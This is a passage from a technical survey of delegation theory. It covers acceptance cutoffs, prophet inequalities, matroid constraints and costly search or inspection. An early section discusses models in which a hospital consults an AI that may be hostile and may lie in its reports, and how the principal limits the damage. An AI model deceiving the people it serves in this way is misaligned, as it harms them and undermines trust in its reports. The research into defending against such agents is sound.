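This reasoning conflicts with Frankel's budgets. A rule that fixes the exact sum of several actions leaves the agent a flat slice of the possible combinations. Alonso and colleagues prove that such a slice is worse than no delegation when the agent's favourites are spread over the whole space, because an agent whose favourite is off the slice might choose any point on it. Frankel's budgets work because the principal knows how the agent trades one decision off against another and is unsure only of the size of the bias. With convex menus, the principal doesn't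 need to know those trade-offs, but does need to know the agent's favourite in each state, or at least a set that contains it.

Payments wouldn't improve the worst case in either model, because an agent might care only about the money and would then choose whatever paid most.

### Two models of delegation to AI

Two papers apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems with uncertain goals. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a hospital consults an AI that either shares its aims or wants to harm it. The hospital gains 1 by treating a patient who needs treatment and loses 1 by treating one who doesn't. It knows what share of patients need treatment and chooses an additional patient attribute for the AI to use. The AI reports how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, and the hospital acts on the report. A hostile AI can lie, but its report must be consistent with the known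 share.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 10% of them. The hospital gains 0.1 per patient at best, if all of the 10% need treatment, and loses 0.1 at worst, if none of them do. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is 45% of all patients and contradicts the known 30%. The hospital can therefore limit the damage by limiting how many patients the attribute singles out. This reduces the possible gain by the same amount, so the hospital should use the AI fully if it puts less than half the weight on the worst case, and otherwise not at all. This is the same cutoff as in the example with A and B.

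The trade-off is worse when need is more evenly balanced. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the hospital gains 0.4. But a hostile AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do, which is also consistent with 40% overall. The hospital then treats the larger group, where nobody needs it, and loses 0.6. It can hedge by using an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients, which limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2. Hedging is best if the weight on the worst case is between one third and one half.

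In Fudenberg and Liang's revised model from April 2026, the hospital fixes the share of each group that it will treat, and the AI chooses the patients. With a fixed rate of 40%, the worst loss in the last example would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. Both versions limit the damage through something the hospital controls or knows independently of the AI, either the treatment rate or the true share who need treatment. The model covers only complete alignment and complete hostility, and the 2025 version leaves partial alignment to future work.

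Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider partial alignment, but they study expected utility rather than the worst case. Their principal assigns probabilities to the agent's beliefs and utilities and to the problems the agent will face. They prove that a principal is willing to delegate every possible decision only if, on learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, it would agree with the agent about which of any two acts is better. The condition is this strict because any disagreement would matter in at least one possible decision.

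Delegating a particular decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance, and the principal can open it or leave it and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average. The agent learns one value that is not in the box. An agent with the principal's preferences would open the box unless it learned that the value wasn't 8, which would raise the average to 2.33. An agent that added a constant between −1.5 and 1 to the value of opening would make the same choices, so the principal would still benefit from delegating. But if that constant is 4 or −3 with equal chance, the average falls to 1.92, and the principal would do better to open the box itself.

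An agent may also have options that the principal lacks. Even a fully hostile agent is then worth using if its worst option for the principal is better than the principal's own best option.

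## Acceptance rules that work for any agent preferences

If a principal doesn't know the agent's preferences and can only allow or forbid actions, it can't guarantee itself more than the best single action gives on average. It can often do much better if it can check what a proposed action is worth before accepting it. By announcing a minimum value in advance and accepting only actions that meet it, the principal can secure at least half of the first-best, and it can choose that minimum without knowing the agent's preferences.

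The rule comes from *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. The principal announces a cutoff τ. The agent sees all the values and proposes one action. The principal checks that action's value and accepts the proposal if the value is at least τ. Otherwise, the principal rejects it, and both parties get nothing. The agent therefore proposes its favourite among the actions worth at least τ.

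The principal loses nothing by hearing only one proposal. The Kleinbergs prove that for any fixed rule the principal uses to pick an action based on the agent's messages, whatever form those messages take, some rule for accepting or rejecting a single proposal has the same outcome. The reasoning is the same as for the taxation principle.

### Proof of the one-half guarantee

Let M = max_i v_i be the value of the best action, so the first-best is E[M]. Assume the values are independent and the agent would rather have any action accepted than none. Let p be the probability that at least one action is worth at least the cutoff τ.

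The value of the accepted action is τ plus the excess over τ. With probability p, at least one action clears the cutoff. The agent then proposes one that does, so the τ part gives the principal pτ on average.

The excess is harder to bound, because the agent may pass over an action worth 100 for one that barely clears. But it can't do this when only one action clears. We therefore count the excess of action i only when no other action clears the cutoff. This has probability at least 1 − p, which is the probability that no action clears at all. Because the values are independent, knowing that the others fall short doesn't change the distribution of v_i. Action i therefore contributes an average excess of at least

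(1 − p) · E[(v_i − τ)⁺]

where x⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best action is one of the n actions, so

Σ_i E[(v_i − τ)⁺] ≥ E[(M − τ)⁺] ≥ E[M] − τ

Putting the two parts together, the principal gets at least

pτ + (1 − p)(E[M] − τ)

Now set τ = E[M]/2. Then τ and E[M] − τ both equal E[M]/2, so the whole expression equals E[M]/2 for any p.

Robert Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg proposed this cutoff in *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (2012). The proof in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* uses the median of M instead. This makes p equal to one half, and the expression is again E[M]/2. (If M can equal its median exactly, the principal may have to reject proposals worth exactly τ.) Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, points out that every cutoff between these two also works, because we can rewrite the bound as

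E[M]/2 + (1 − 2p)(E[M]/2 − τ)

The rewritten bound also limits the loss from a wrong cutoff. Since 1 − 2p lies between −1 and 1, moving the cutoff away from E[M]/2 lowers the guarantee by at most the distance moved. For example, a principal that overestimates the first-best by 10% sets its cutoff too high by 5% of E[M] and still gets at least 45% of the first-best.

### How much a cutoff protects the principal

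Suppose there are two actions, and each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The first-best is 2/3, so the cutoff is 1/3. The table gives the principal's expected utility for three kinds of agent.

| Action the agent prefers | Principal accepts anything | Principal uses a cutoff of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| The more valuable one | 0.667 | 0.642 |
| Either, regardless of value | 0.500 | 0.593 |
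| The less valuable one | 0.333 | 0.543 |

The cutoff lowers the principal's utility very little if the agent shares its preferences, and greatly reduces the loss if the agent's preferences are the reverse of the principal's. The theorem guarantees only 0.333 here, but the principal gets 0.543, or 81% of the first-best, even with the worst agent.

Checking helps most in the example by Khodabakhsh and colleagues in which every menu gives the principal about 1/n, where n is the number of actions. If the principal accepts only actions worth almost 1, it gets the whole first-best. With 100 actions, its utility rises from 0.01 to 0.63. Accepting only good actions also achieves the first-best whenever every action is worth either nothing or the same fixed amount, because the principal then doesn't care which good action the agent picks.

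### What the guarantee assumes

The proof doesn't use the agent's utilities, so the guarantee holds even if they are unknown, depend on the values in any way, or are chosen by an adversary who has seen every value. The principal needs only a good estimate of E[M].

The agent must want some action accepted. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* gives the example of a single action that is worth 1 to the principal and nothing to the agent. The agent loses nothing by proposing nothing, so no acceptance rule can guarantee the principal anything. The fully hostile agent of the previous section, whose utility is −v_i, would never make a proposal. The worst agent the theorem allows wants an action accepted but prefers the least valuable one that passes. An operator whose machine has broken down probably wants an action accepted, but one who is fond of the old machine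 might not. If the principal knows which actions the agent would refuse to propose, it can leave them out of its calculation and secure half of what the best remaining action would give.

Independence is also essential. Suppose action 0 is always worth 1. Action 1 is worth 2 half the time, action 2 is worth 4 a quarter of the time, and so on up to action 10, which is worth 1,024 about one time in a thousand. Actions 1 to 10 are otherwise worth nothing. An action is good only if all the lower-numbered ones are, so the values are correlated. The first-best is 6. But if the agent always prefers the lower number, no deterministic acceptance rule gives the principal more than 1. Let action r be the lowest-numbered action the principal would accept when it is good. Whenever a higher-numbered action is good, so is r, and the agent proposes r. The principal therefore gets 2^r with probability 2^(−r),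 an average of 1 for every r.

### The gambler and the prophet

The one-half guarantee is closely related to the prophet inequality, a result about gambling from the 1970s usually attributed to Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston. A gambler sees n independent random offers one at a time and has to take or refuse each one before seeing the next. A prophet knows all the offers in advance and takes the largest. The theorem is that a gambler who knows the distributions can get at least half as much as the prophet on average. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that the gambler can do this by setting a single cutoff and taking the first offer above it.

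The agent proposes its favourite among the actions that clear the principal's cutoff. A gambler who used the same cutoff would take the same action if the offers arrived in the order of the agent's preferences, favourite first, and the prophet would get the first-best.

In the classical version of the problem, the order doesn't depend on the offers, but in delegation the agent's order may depend on all the values at once. The proof above covers this case too, because it counts an action's excess only when no other action clears the cutoff, and then the order doesn't matter.

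A gambler who knows the order of the offers can do better than by using a single cutoff. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prophet Inequalities* that the best strategy is to take an offer if it exceeds what the gambler can expect from continuing. With two offers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gambler should take the first if it is at least 1/2 and otherwise accept the second. This yields 0.625 on average, compared with 0.593 for a cutoff of 1/3 on both.

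A principal that knows which of two such actions the agent always prefers can do the same. It accepts the agent's favourite only if its value is at least 1/2, and always accepts the other action. But if the principal is wrong about which action the agent prefers, the agent always proposes the one with no cutoff, and the principal gets only 0.5. The common cutoff gives 0.593 whichever action the agent prefers.

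### Why one half is the limit

Suppose a safe action is always worth 1, and a risky action is worth 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers the safe action. A fully informed principal takes the risky action when it succeeds and the safe one otherwise, so the first-best is 1 + (1 − ε) = 2 − ε.

If the principal is willing to accept the safe action, the agent always proposes it and the principal gets 1. If the principal rejects the safe action, it gets the risky action when that succeeds, which is also worth 1 on average. With ε = 0.01, the principal gets 1 out of a possible 1.99, and this share approaches one half as ε shrinks. Knowing the agent's preferences doesn't help the principal in this example.

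Accepting the safe action only with some probability wouldn't help much either if the agent gains very little from the risky one. To get the agent to propose a successful risky action, the principal would have to accept the safe action so rarely that it would be nearly useless as a fallback.

The guarantee doesn't necessarily improve when all the actions are alike, unlike the two in this example. The Kleinbergs consider a large number of identically distributed projects. Each is usually worth about 1 to the principal and attractive to the agent, but very occasionally it is worth far more to the principal and is less attractive to the agent. If the principal accepts ordinary projects often enough to benefit from them, the agent nearly always has one to propose instead of a rare valuable one. The first-best is close to 2, but no rule gives the principal much more than 1.

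The guarantee improves if the agent's tastes are also independent of the values. The Kleinbergs show that the principal can then get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the first-best. In their proof, they assume that the values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and they set the cutoff so that there is a 1/e chance that no action clears it.

The principal then accepts something with probability 1 − 1/e. Because the agent's tastes are unrelated to value, the accepted action is in effect a random draw from the values above τ. Write v for the value of any one action. The probability that it clears the cutoff is 1 − e^(−1/n), which is less than 1/n. So for any level y above the cutoff, the probability that the accepted action is worth more than y is at least

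(1 − 1/e) · n · P(v > y) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · P(M > y)

The last step holds because M exceeds y only if at least one of the n actions does. The same bound holds for levels below the cutoff because any accepted action exceeds them. The average of a nonnegative random number depends only on its probabilities of exceeding each level, so the principal gets at least 1 − 1/e of E[M]. No rule that depends only on the principal's value can guarantee more under these assumptions.

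If the principal can also observe the agent's payoff from the proposed action, the guarantee rises to about 74.5% when there are many actions. The rule that achieves this treats actions as if they arrived in order of the agent's payoff, starting with the highest. The principal accepts early actions only if they are especially valuable, just as a gambler should be choosy early on.

### The best rule when the agent's payoffs are observable

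Armstrong and Vickers look for the best acceptance rule rather than a guarantee. In their model, the principal can verify the agent's payoff u and its own payoff v from the proposed project. It knows the joint distribution of the two payoffs, but not how many projects the agent has. They prove that the best rule accepts a project if v is at least a cutoff r(u) that depends on the agent's payoff.

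If the principal accepts a project exactly at the cutoff, it gets r(u). If it rejects such projects, the agent proposes its next favourite among the acceptable ones. At the best cutoff, the principal is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so r(u) equals the expected value of the agent's next proposal. The gambler's best strategy has the same form, with the next offer in place of the next proposal. The cutoff rises with u because an agent that loses a project it values highly is more likely to have another acceptable one. At u = 0 the agent has no other project to propose, so the cutoff is zero.

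For example, suppose the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The agent's payoff from each is uniform between 0 and 1, and the principal's is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of the agent's. The best cutoff is then

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

With an average of two projects, the principal should accept a project that gives the agent 0.5 only if it is worth at least 0.2 to the principal. For a project that gives the agent 1, the cutoff is 0.33.

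We can compare this rule with the best cutoff that ignores the agent's payoff, and with accepting every project worth more than zero.

| Average number of projects | First-best | Best rule using both payoffs | Best single cutoff | Accept anything above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.694 | 0.497 |

In this example, observing the agent's payoff adds 1% to the principal's utility in the first row and 3% in the second. With ten projects, having a suitable cutoff matters far more than adjusting it to the agent. But the best single cutoff, like the best rule, depends on the distributions, and is about 0.2 in the first row and 0.56 in the second.

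The model also covers a principal that cares about the agent's payoff, such as a merger authority that wants to maximize the sum of profits and consumer welfare. With the same uniform distributions and an average of four possible mergers, the authority's best rule is to approve exactly those mergers that don't harm consumers. If firms have fewer options on average, it should also approve some mergers that harm consumers slightly, and if they have more, it should reject some that benefit consumers.

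### When the principal can't check in time

All these rules require the principal to learn the proposal's value before deciding, but the principal doesn't have to foresee how the action will turn out. Armstrong and Vickers note that the payoffs can be expected values, as long as both parties have the same information about the project when the agent chooses it.

This condition fails if the agent knows something that a check won't reveal. A firm can test a machine's speed, but only the operator may know whether it suits the materials the factory uses. If the firm learns this only after buying the machine, the cutoff is useless unless the firm can return the machine. A health service usually can't reverse a treatment, so it has to rely on a menu.

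Small measurement errors lower the guarantee only slightly. Suppose each measurement is within e of the true value, the measurements of different actions are independent, and the agent can predict them. If the principal sets its cutoff at half the expected highest measurement, the theorem applies to the measured values. The highest measurement is at most e below M, and the accepted action is worth at most e less than its measurement, so the principal still gets at least E[M]/2 − 1.5e on average.

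A principal that can verify more projects can do better than one half. Armstrong and Vickers point out that if the principal knows how many projects the agent has and can easily verify them all, it can secure the first-best by requiring the agent to present every project and then choosing for itself. This doesn't work when the number of projects is uncertain, or when the agent can invent slightly worse versions of its favourite to reach the required number.

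### Rejection has to be credible

The principal also has to reject proposals that it would rather accept. In the example with two actions and a cutoff of 1/3, both actions fall below the cutoff one time in nine. The better of the two is then worth 0.22 on average, but the principal gets nothing. The agent may report that it has nothing acceptable, and the principal will be tempted to lower the cutoff.

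If the agent expects the principal to accept actions below the cutoff, the cutoff has no effect. The agent proposes its favourite action, however little the principal values it, and the principal gets the utilities in the table's first column. With an agent that prefers the less valuable action, the principal's utility falls from 0.543 to 0.333. If the agent shares the principal's preferences, keeping to the cutoff lowers the principal's utility by only about 0.025 on average. The principal can let the agent propose again after a rejection, provided the cutoff stays the same, since the agent would have proposed its favourite acceptable action the first time.

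Random acceptance requires even stronger commitment. In an example from Armstrong and Vickers, the agent has two projects, and each is equally likely to be good or poor. A good project gives the agent 0.5 and the principal 1, while a poor one gives the agent 0.9 and the principal 0.1. The best deterministic rule accepts only good projects and gives the principal 0.75. If the principal also accepts poor projects half the time, proposing one gives the agent only 0.45 on average, so it still proposes a good project when it has one, and the principal's utility rises to 0.7625. But as with the menu of lotteries, the principal must randomize even when it knows that the agent has nothing better.

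Repeated dealings can make the threat of rejection credible, as Armstrong and Vickers note, citing earlier work on relationships within firms. An authority that reviews hundreds of mergers has a reason to reject a mildly beneficial one, because an exception would encourage other firms to test the rule. A firm that replaces one machine every twenty years has much less to lose by making an exception.

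## Sets of actions, costly search and costly inspection

The one-half guarantee assumes that the principal needs only one action, that the agent learns every value for free before proposing anything, and that the principal can check a proposal for free. But a firm may have to equip a whole workshop, a recruiter pays for every interview, investments expire while an adviser is still looking, and an audit can cost more than the audited item is worth. The guarantee largely survives when the principal needs several actions, but costly search, expiring options and costly checks can each destroy it.

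### Proposing a set

Suppose the agent proposes a set of actions, and each party's utility from the set is the sum of its utilities from the actions in it. The principal checks the value of every action, then accepts or rejects the whole set. A constraint determines which sets are feasible, and the first-best is now the expected value of the best feasible set.

A constraint is downward-closed if removing actions from a feasible set always leaves a feasible set. Most practical limits have this property. For example, if three machines fit in a workshop, any two of them fit as well. A matching constraint, where the actions are pairings of workers with jobs and no worker or job can be in two pairs, is also downward-closed.

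A matroid is a downward-closed constraint where, whenever one feasible set has more members than another, we can add some action from the larger set to the smaller one and keep it feasible. "At most five machines" is a matroid, and so is "at most one machine per department". A limit on floor space usually isn't. If a workshop has room for one large machine or two small ones, the two small machines are the larger set, but neither fits beside the large one.

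### How far the link with gambling goes

When only one action is chosen, the agent picks the one a gambler would pick if the offers arrived in the agent's order of preference. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Choice with Combinatorial Constraints*, asked when this is still true for sets of actions. Their gambler has a cutoff for each action and takes every offer that clears its cutoff and fits with the offers already taken. In a matroid, the agent can always find its best set by going down its list of acceptable actions from favourite to least favourite and taking whatever still fits. It therefore proposes the same set the gambler would collect.

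This can fail without a matroid, as in the workshop example. Suppose the agent gets 3 from the large machine and 2 from each small one, while the principal gets 10 from the large machine and 1 from each small one. If a gambler sees the large machine first, they take it and get 10. The agent picks the two small machines instead, because together they give it 4 rather than 3, and the principal gets 2. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the exact match holds only for matroids.

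Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, had already found a looser link that holds for every downward-closed constraint. They compare the principal with a gambler whose offers are ordered by an adversary who has seen all the values. The gambler takes everything that fits, so he ends up with a maximal acceptable set, one he can't extend. The adversary orders the offers so that he gets the least valuable such set. The agent gains from every extra action, so it also proposes a maximal acceptable set, and the principal gets at least as much as the gambler. In the workshop, the adversary would present the small machines first, and the gambler would also get 2.

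Combined with known results about such gamblers, this gave the principal a quarter of the first-best for matroids, 18% for matchings and 9% for limits such as floor space.

### One half for every matroid

In November 2026, *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* raised the guarantee for matroids from a quarter to one half, using a deterministic, agent-oblivious rule. No deterministic rule can guarantee more, even for a single action. The principal's values must be independent, but the agent's utilities can depend on those values and on one another in any way.

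The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the principal can have any k actions. Let e_i be the expected excess of action i over a common cutoff t:

e_i = E[(v_i − t)⁺]

The principal chooses t so that the expected excesses add up to kt. We assume for now that no single e_i is larger than t. The principal accepts any set of at most k actions that all clear the cutoff.

Let N be the number of actions that clear. The agent proposes k of them, or all of them if N is smaller than k, and each is worth at least t. If fewer than k other actions clear, the agent has room for action i whenever it clears, so the principal gets the whole excess of action i. Whether this happens depends only on the other actions' values, which are independent of v_i. The principal therefore gets at least

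t · E[min(N, k)] + Σ_i e_i · P(fewer than k other actions clear)

If N is below k and action i is not among the N, fewer than k others clear, so we can bound the expression by considering two cases. If N is at least k, the first term contributes kt. If N is below k, the first term contributes t for each action that clears, which is at least that action's e_i, and the second term contributes e_i for each action that doesn't. The total is then at least the sum of all the e_i, which is also kt. The principal therefore gets at least kt on average.

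The first-best is at most twice this. Each of the best k actions is worth at most t plus its excess, so together they are worth at most kt plus the sum of all the excesses. That sum is kt on average.

This argument fails if one action's expected excess is larger than t, as happens when an action is rarely good but extremely valuable when it is. The general rule puts such actions in a block of their own, with a higher cutoff and reserved places, then repeats the procedure for the remaining actions and places.

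An example in *Optimal Matroid Prophets* shows why the reserved places matter. The principal can have any two of three actions. Action r is worth 12 to the principal with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, while actions a and b are always worth 1 each. The agent gets 1 from r and 2 from each of the others. If the only restriction is the original limit of two actions, the agent always proposes a and b, and the principal gets 2.

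The rule reserves one place for r, with a cutoff of 2.4, and leaves one place for a or b. The agent now proposes r whenever it is good, together with one of the safe actions, and the principal gets 4 on average. This is 0.75 below the first-best of 4.75 because r's place stays empty when r is worthless, although b could have filled it.

The principal can compute the blocks and cutoffs in polynomial time when the values have finitely many possibilities. The guaranteed share can also exceed one half when the principal can have many actions. Banihashem and colleagues show that it approaches 100% as k grows if the agent's utilities are independent of the principal's values.

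### Why the agent must gain something from every action

*Optimal Matroid Prophets* assumes that an indifferent agent chooses the proposal that is worst for the principal, whereas in the model with menus the agent broke ties in the principal's favor. The guarantee still holds if the agent gets a strictly positive utility from every action. The agent then never leaves out an acceptable action that would fit, because adding it would make the agent strictly better off. Every proposal is therefore a maximal acceptable set, and the proof covers all such sets, including the one worth least to the principal.

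Without that gain, the agent may leave an action out. Suppose the agent in the example gets 0 from r instead of 1. It may then propose only a or b, which lowers the principal's utility from 4 to 1. Bechtel and Dughmi allow agent utilities of zero and state that their results hold for any way of breaking ties. The earlier case of a single action worth nothing to the agent is a counterexample, so their guarantees need the same assumption.

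Any positive utility for the agent from r, even 0.001, is enough to restore the full guarantee. But a principal that relies on such a small gain has little protection if writing up a proposal takes the agent some effort, because the agent's net gain may then be negative.

### Constraints that are not matroids

No gambler can guarantee a constant share of what a prophet gets under general downward-closed constraints. The gambler must accept or refuse early offers before knowing which later offers they will be combined with. A principal sees the whole proposal at once, so it can require a minimum total value. Banihashem and colleagues combined such a minimum with cutoffs on single actions and proved that the principal can always guarantee a constant share of the first-best. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* gives this share as 0.1098.

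Banihashem and colleagues thought that neither kind of cutoff would be enough by itself. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, also from November 2026, proves that a minimum total alone guarantees 30%. Let W be the value of the best feasible set and z the minimum total, and let e(z) be the sum of the actions' expected excesses over z. The principal gets at least

z · P(W ≥ z) + e(z) · P(W < z)

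The first term reflects that the agent proposes a set worth at least z whenever it can. The second term counts an action's excess over z only when no set without that action is worth at least z, because every acceptable proposal must then include it.

Now we scale the values so that the best choice of z makes this expression equal to 1. Then W exceeds any level x above 1 with probability at most 1/x. This bound alone doesn't limit the average of W, because the area under the curve 1/x is infinite, so we also use the fact that W is a total of independent values. If we cap each action's value at 1.5, the variance of the best total is at most 1.5 times its mean. A best total with a high mean would therefore nearly always be high, which would contradict the 1/x bound. Together, these two bounds show that the first-best is less than 10/3, so the principal gets more than 3/10 of it.

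A more elaborate family of rules raises the guarantee to slightly over 29/70, or about 41.4%. These rules cap how much any one action counts towards the total and separately accept single actions of high enough value, so that the agent can't always replace a very valuable action with several mediocre ones. The proof assumes that every rule in the family does worse than this and derives inequalities that an exact computer calculation shows to be contradictory. The result doesn't bound the time needed to find the right rule.

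The guarantee can't reach one half. In the following example, a workshop has 3 units of floor space.

| Machine | Agent's utility | Value to the principal | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 a third of the time, otherwise nothing | 1 |
| B | 2 | 9 a third of the time, otherwise nothing | 2 |
| E | 4 | Always 3 | 2 |
| C | 8 | Always 10 | 3 |
| J | Almost 0 | 900 one time in a hundred, otherwise nothing | 3 |

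The first-best is 20.22. The agent likes C most, then A with E, then A with B, and likes J least, so the principal can get J, which is worth 9 on average, only when it would accept nothing else.

If the principal accepts C, the agent always proposes it and the principal gets 10. If the principal rejects C, it has to decide whether to accept A with E when A is good. If it does, it gets 12 whenever A is good and at most 9 on average otherwise, so its overall average is at most 10. If it doesn't, it can get 18 from A and B when both are good and at most 9 on average otherwise, so its overall average is again at most 10. No deterministic rule therefore gives more than 10 on average, or 49.5% of the first-best.

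The principal would like to accept A with E only when B is bad, but can't check B because it isn't part of that proposal.

In a version of this example, even rules that accept proposals at random can guarantee at most 30/61, or 49.2%, of the first-best. A computer-assisted family of examples lowers this limit to 48.1%. The table gives the guaranteed shares of the first-best before and after November 2026.

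| Constraint | Earlier guarantee | Guarantee now | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Matroid | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Matching | 18% | 41.4% | 50% |
| Floor space | 11% | 41.4% | 49.2% |
| Any downward-closed constraint | 11% | 41.4% | 48.1% |

### Limits on how much the agent can examine

The agent may be unable to examine every option. A recruitment agency, for example, might have time for only ten interviews and would use the results of earlier ones to choose later candidates. Bechtel and Dughmi call this delegated stochastic probing. They compare the principal's utility with what it would get if it did the search itself under the same limit.

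In their solution, the principal fixes a list of candidates in advance and accepts proposals only from it. The agency then has no reason to interview anyone else, and the problem becomes the earlier one, in which the agent sees every value. The principal can no longer adapt the search to early results, but if the limit on interviews is a matroid, as a limit of ten is, the best fixed list still secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what an adaptive search would give.

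The two losses multiply, so a firm that hires one person is guaranteed half of 63%, or about 32%. The earlier bound for matroids was a quarter, so a firm that hires several people under a matroid constraint was guaranteed only 16%. With the new bound of one half, the same argument guarantees that firm about 32% as well.

Bechtel and Dughmi also show when random acceptance can help. In the earlier example, a safe action is worth 1, a risky one has a 1% chance of being worth 100, and no deterministic rule gives the principal more than 1 on average. Suppose the agent gets 1 from the safe action and 0.99 from the risky one if it succeeds. If the principal accepts the safe action only 98% of the time, the agent expects 0.98 from proposing it, so it proposes the risky action whenever that succeeds. The principal then gets an average of 1.97 out of a possible 1.99. This works because the agent values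 the safe action and a successful risky one almost equally.

### When the agent pays to search

An agent who faces only a limit on the number of interviews is willing to use all of them, but may not be if each interview has a cost. In the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in 1978, a searcher pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best prize found. In *Delegated Pandora's Box*, Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) let an agent do the searching. In their standard model, the principal and the agent both incur a cost for each box the agent opens.

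An acceptance rule now has to give the agent a reason both to search and to propose something good. Suppose there are many candidates, and each interview costs the firm and the agency 1 each. One candidate in ten is worth 100 to the firm and 5 to the agency. Another one in ten is worth nothing to the firm and 50 to the agency, perhaps because a client has promised the agency a favour. The rest are worth nothing to either.

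A firm that did its own search would need ten interviews on average and would net 90. If it delegates and accepts only the candidates it values, each interview costs the agency 1 and earns it 0.5 on average, so the agency never starts. If the firm accepts anyone, the agency searches until it finds a candidate worth 50 to itself, and the firm pays for the interviews and gains nothing. The best deterministic rule is to accept anyone from a list of six candidates, which gives the firm about 22.

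Bechtel and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of actions, even when the principal needs only one. Reducing search costs by a constant factor doesn't restore a constant share. They do obtain a constant share for matroids when each action has only two possible outcomes. In the simplest such case, each action either succeeds or fails, so the agent keeps its whole reward if the principal accepts successes. The loss in the example comes from a third outcome that rewards only the agency.

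If the principal pays for the search, the agent has no reason to stop while there may be something it would like better. Bechtel and colleagues prove that this arrangement can't guarantee a constant share either, unless the delegated search is also cheaper than the principal's own.

The principal can guarantee a constant share for matroids, matchings and limits like floor space if it can decide in advance how to split the cost of examining each action with the agent. Suppose an interview costs 1, of which the firm pays 0.6 and the agency 0.4. If the firm accepts only the candidates it values, the agency expects to gain 0.5 from each interview, which is more than the 0.4 it pays, so it searches. It stops at the first such candidate, since no other acceptable one is better for it. The firm gets 94 on average, more than the 90 it would get by searching alone, because the agency pays part of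 the cost.

### When options expire

An adviser looking for investments often has to recommend one before seeing later options. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies a model in which n options arrive one at a time, and the agent must either propose the current option or discard it for good. The agent can make only one proposal, and the search ends there whether or not the principal accepts.

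The principal loses utility because the agent waits too long. In their two-round example, the first option gives the agent 3 and the principal either 8, with probability 1/4, or 1. The second gives the principal 4 and the agent either 16, with probability 1/4, or 2. A principal that did the search itself would take the first option if it was worth 8 to it and otherwise wait, for an average of 5. If the principal instead accepts whatever the agent proposes, the agent always discards the first option, because waiting gives it 5.5 on average rather than 3, and the principal gets 4.

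The best deterministic rule rejects the second option when it is worth 16 to the agent, even though the option is then worth 4 to the principal. The agent then expects little from waiting, so it proposes the first option when that option is worth 8, and the principal gets 4.25.

With more rounds, the principal's share can fall to order 1/n. In the example that shows this, each option is worth 1 to the principal with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The agent's utility from the option is independent of its value to the principal and takes one of n equally likely values, each n⁴ times the next lower one.

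In any given round, an option that is good for the principal and on a particular level appears with probability only 1/n². If the principal would accept a higher level in some later round, the agent discards what it has and waits, because its utility there is at least n⁴ times as large. The levels at which the agent proposes in a later round are therefore no higher than those at which it proposes in an earlier one. In a grid of n rounds by n levels, the squares where the agent proposes form a staircase of at most 2n − 1 squares, so the principal gets at most (2n − 1)/n² from a deterministic rule. With 10 rounds this is 0.19, compared with 0.65 if the principal searched for itself, and with 100 rounds it is 0.02, compared with 0.63. Braun and colleagues prove that letting the principal accept at random doesn't change the order of the loss.

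The principal can always secure a share of 1/n by accepting options only in the round with the highest expected value. If the agent can see k rounds ahead, or can make k proposals, the worst-case share rises to order k/n.

A principal that faces only the expiry of options, or only the agent's preferences, can secure half of what a prophet gets, so neither problem alone would cause a loss this large.

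The example also relies on enormous differences in the agent's payoffs. With 10 rounds, the agent's best option is worth 10^36 times as much to it as its worst. Let α be this ratio. Braun and colleagues give a rule that secures a share of order log log α / log α, regardless of the number of rounds, and prove that no rule can guarantee a share of higher order. The rule sorts options into groups worth similar amounts to the agent and accepts only options from the group that is best for the principal, so the agent has little to gain by waiting.

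A second bound depends on how similar the parties' utilities are. If each option's utility to one party is within a factor β of its utility to the other, the principal can guarantee a share of order 1/log β.

Both rules require the principal to know the agent's utilities. If the principal never learns them, the best share it can guarantee in terms of α falls to order 1/α. In terms of β, Braun and colleagues give a rule that guarantees a share of order 1/β and prove that no rule can guarantee a share of higher order than 1/√β.

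### When checking costs money

So far the principal has learned the value of a proposal for free. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, the agent can lie about an action's value, and the principal pays c_i to inspect action i. The principal can inspect several actions before choosing, or choose one without inspecting it. It may also have to pay a fixed fee to consult the agent.

Suppose a firm chooses among 100 machines, each independently worth 10 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The first-best is 6.34. If an inspection costs 1, the firm shouldn't search by itself, because it would pay 1 for a 1% chance of finding 10. If it picks a machine blindly, it gets 0.1 on average. But if it asks the operator to propose a machine and inspects only that one, it gets 9 whenever at least one machine is good, for an average of 5.7.

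An inspection that costs 10 or more can never gain the firm more than it costs. An operator that always prefers the same machine will then recommend it regardless of its value, and the firm again gets 0.1, which is 1.6% of the first-best. With more machines, this percentage can be arbitrarily small, so, as Hajiaghayi and Shin note, no rule can guarantee a constant share of the first-best in this model.

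*Delegation with Costly Inspection* uses a weaker benchmark, the most that any agent-oblivious rule can guarantee at the same inspection costs. If consulting the agent is free, this is at most

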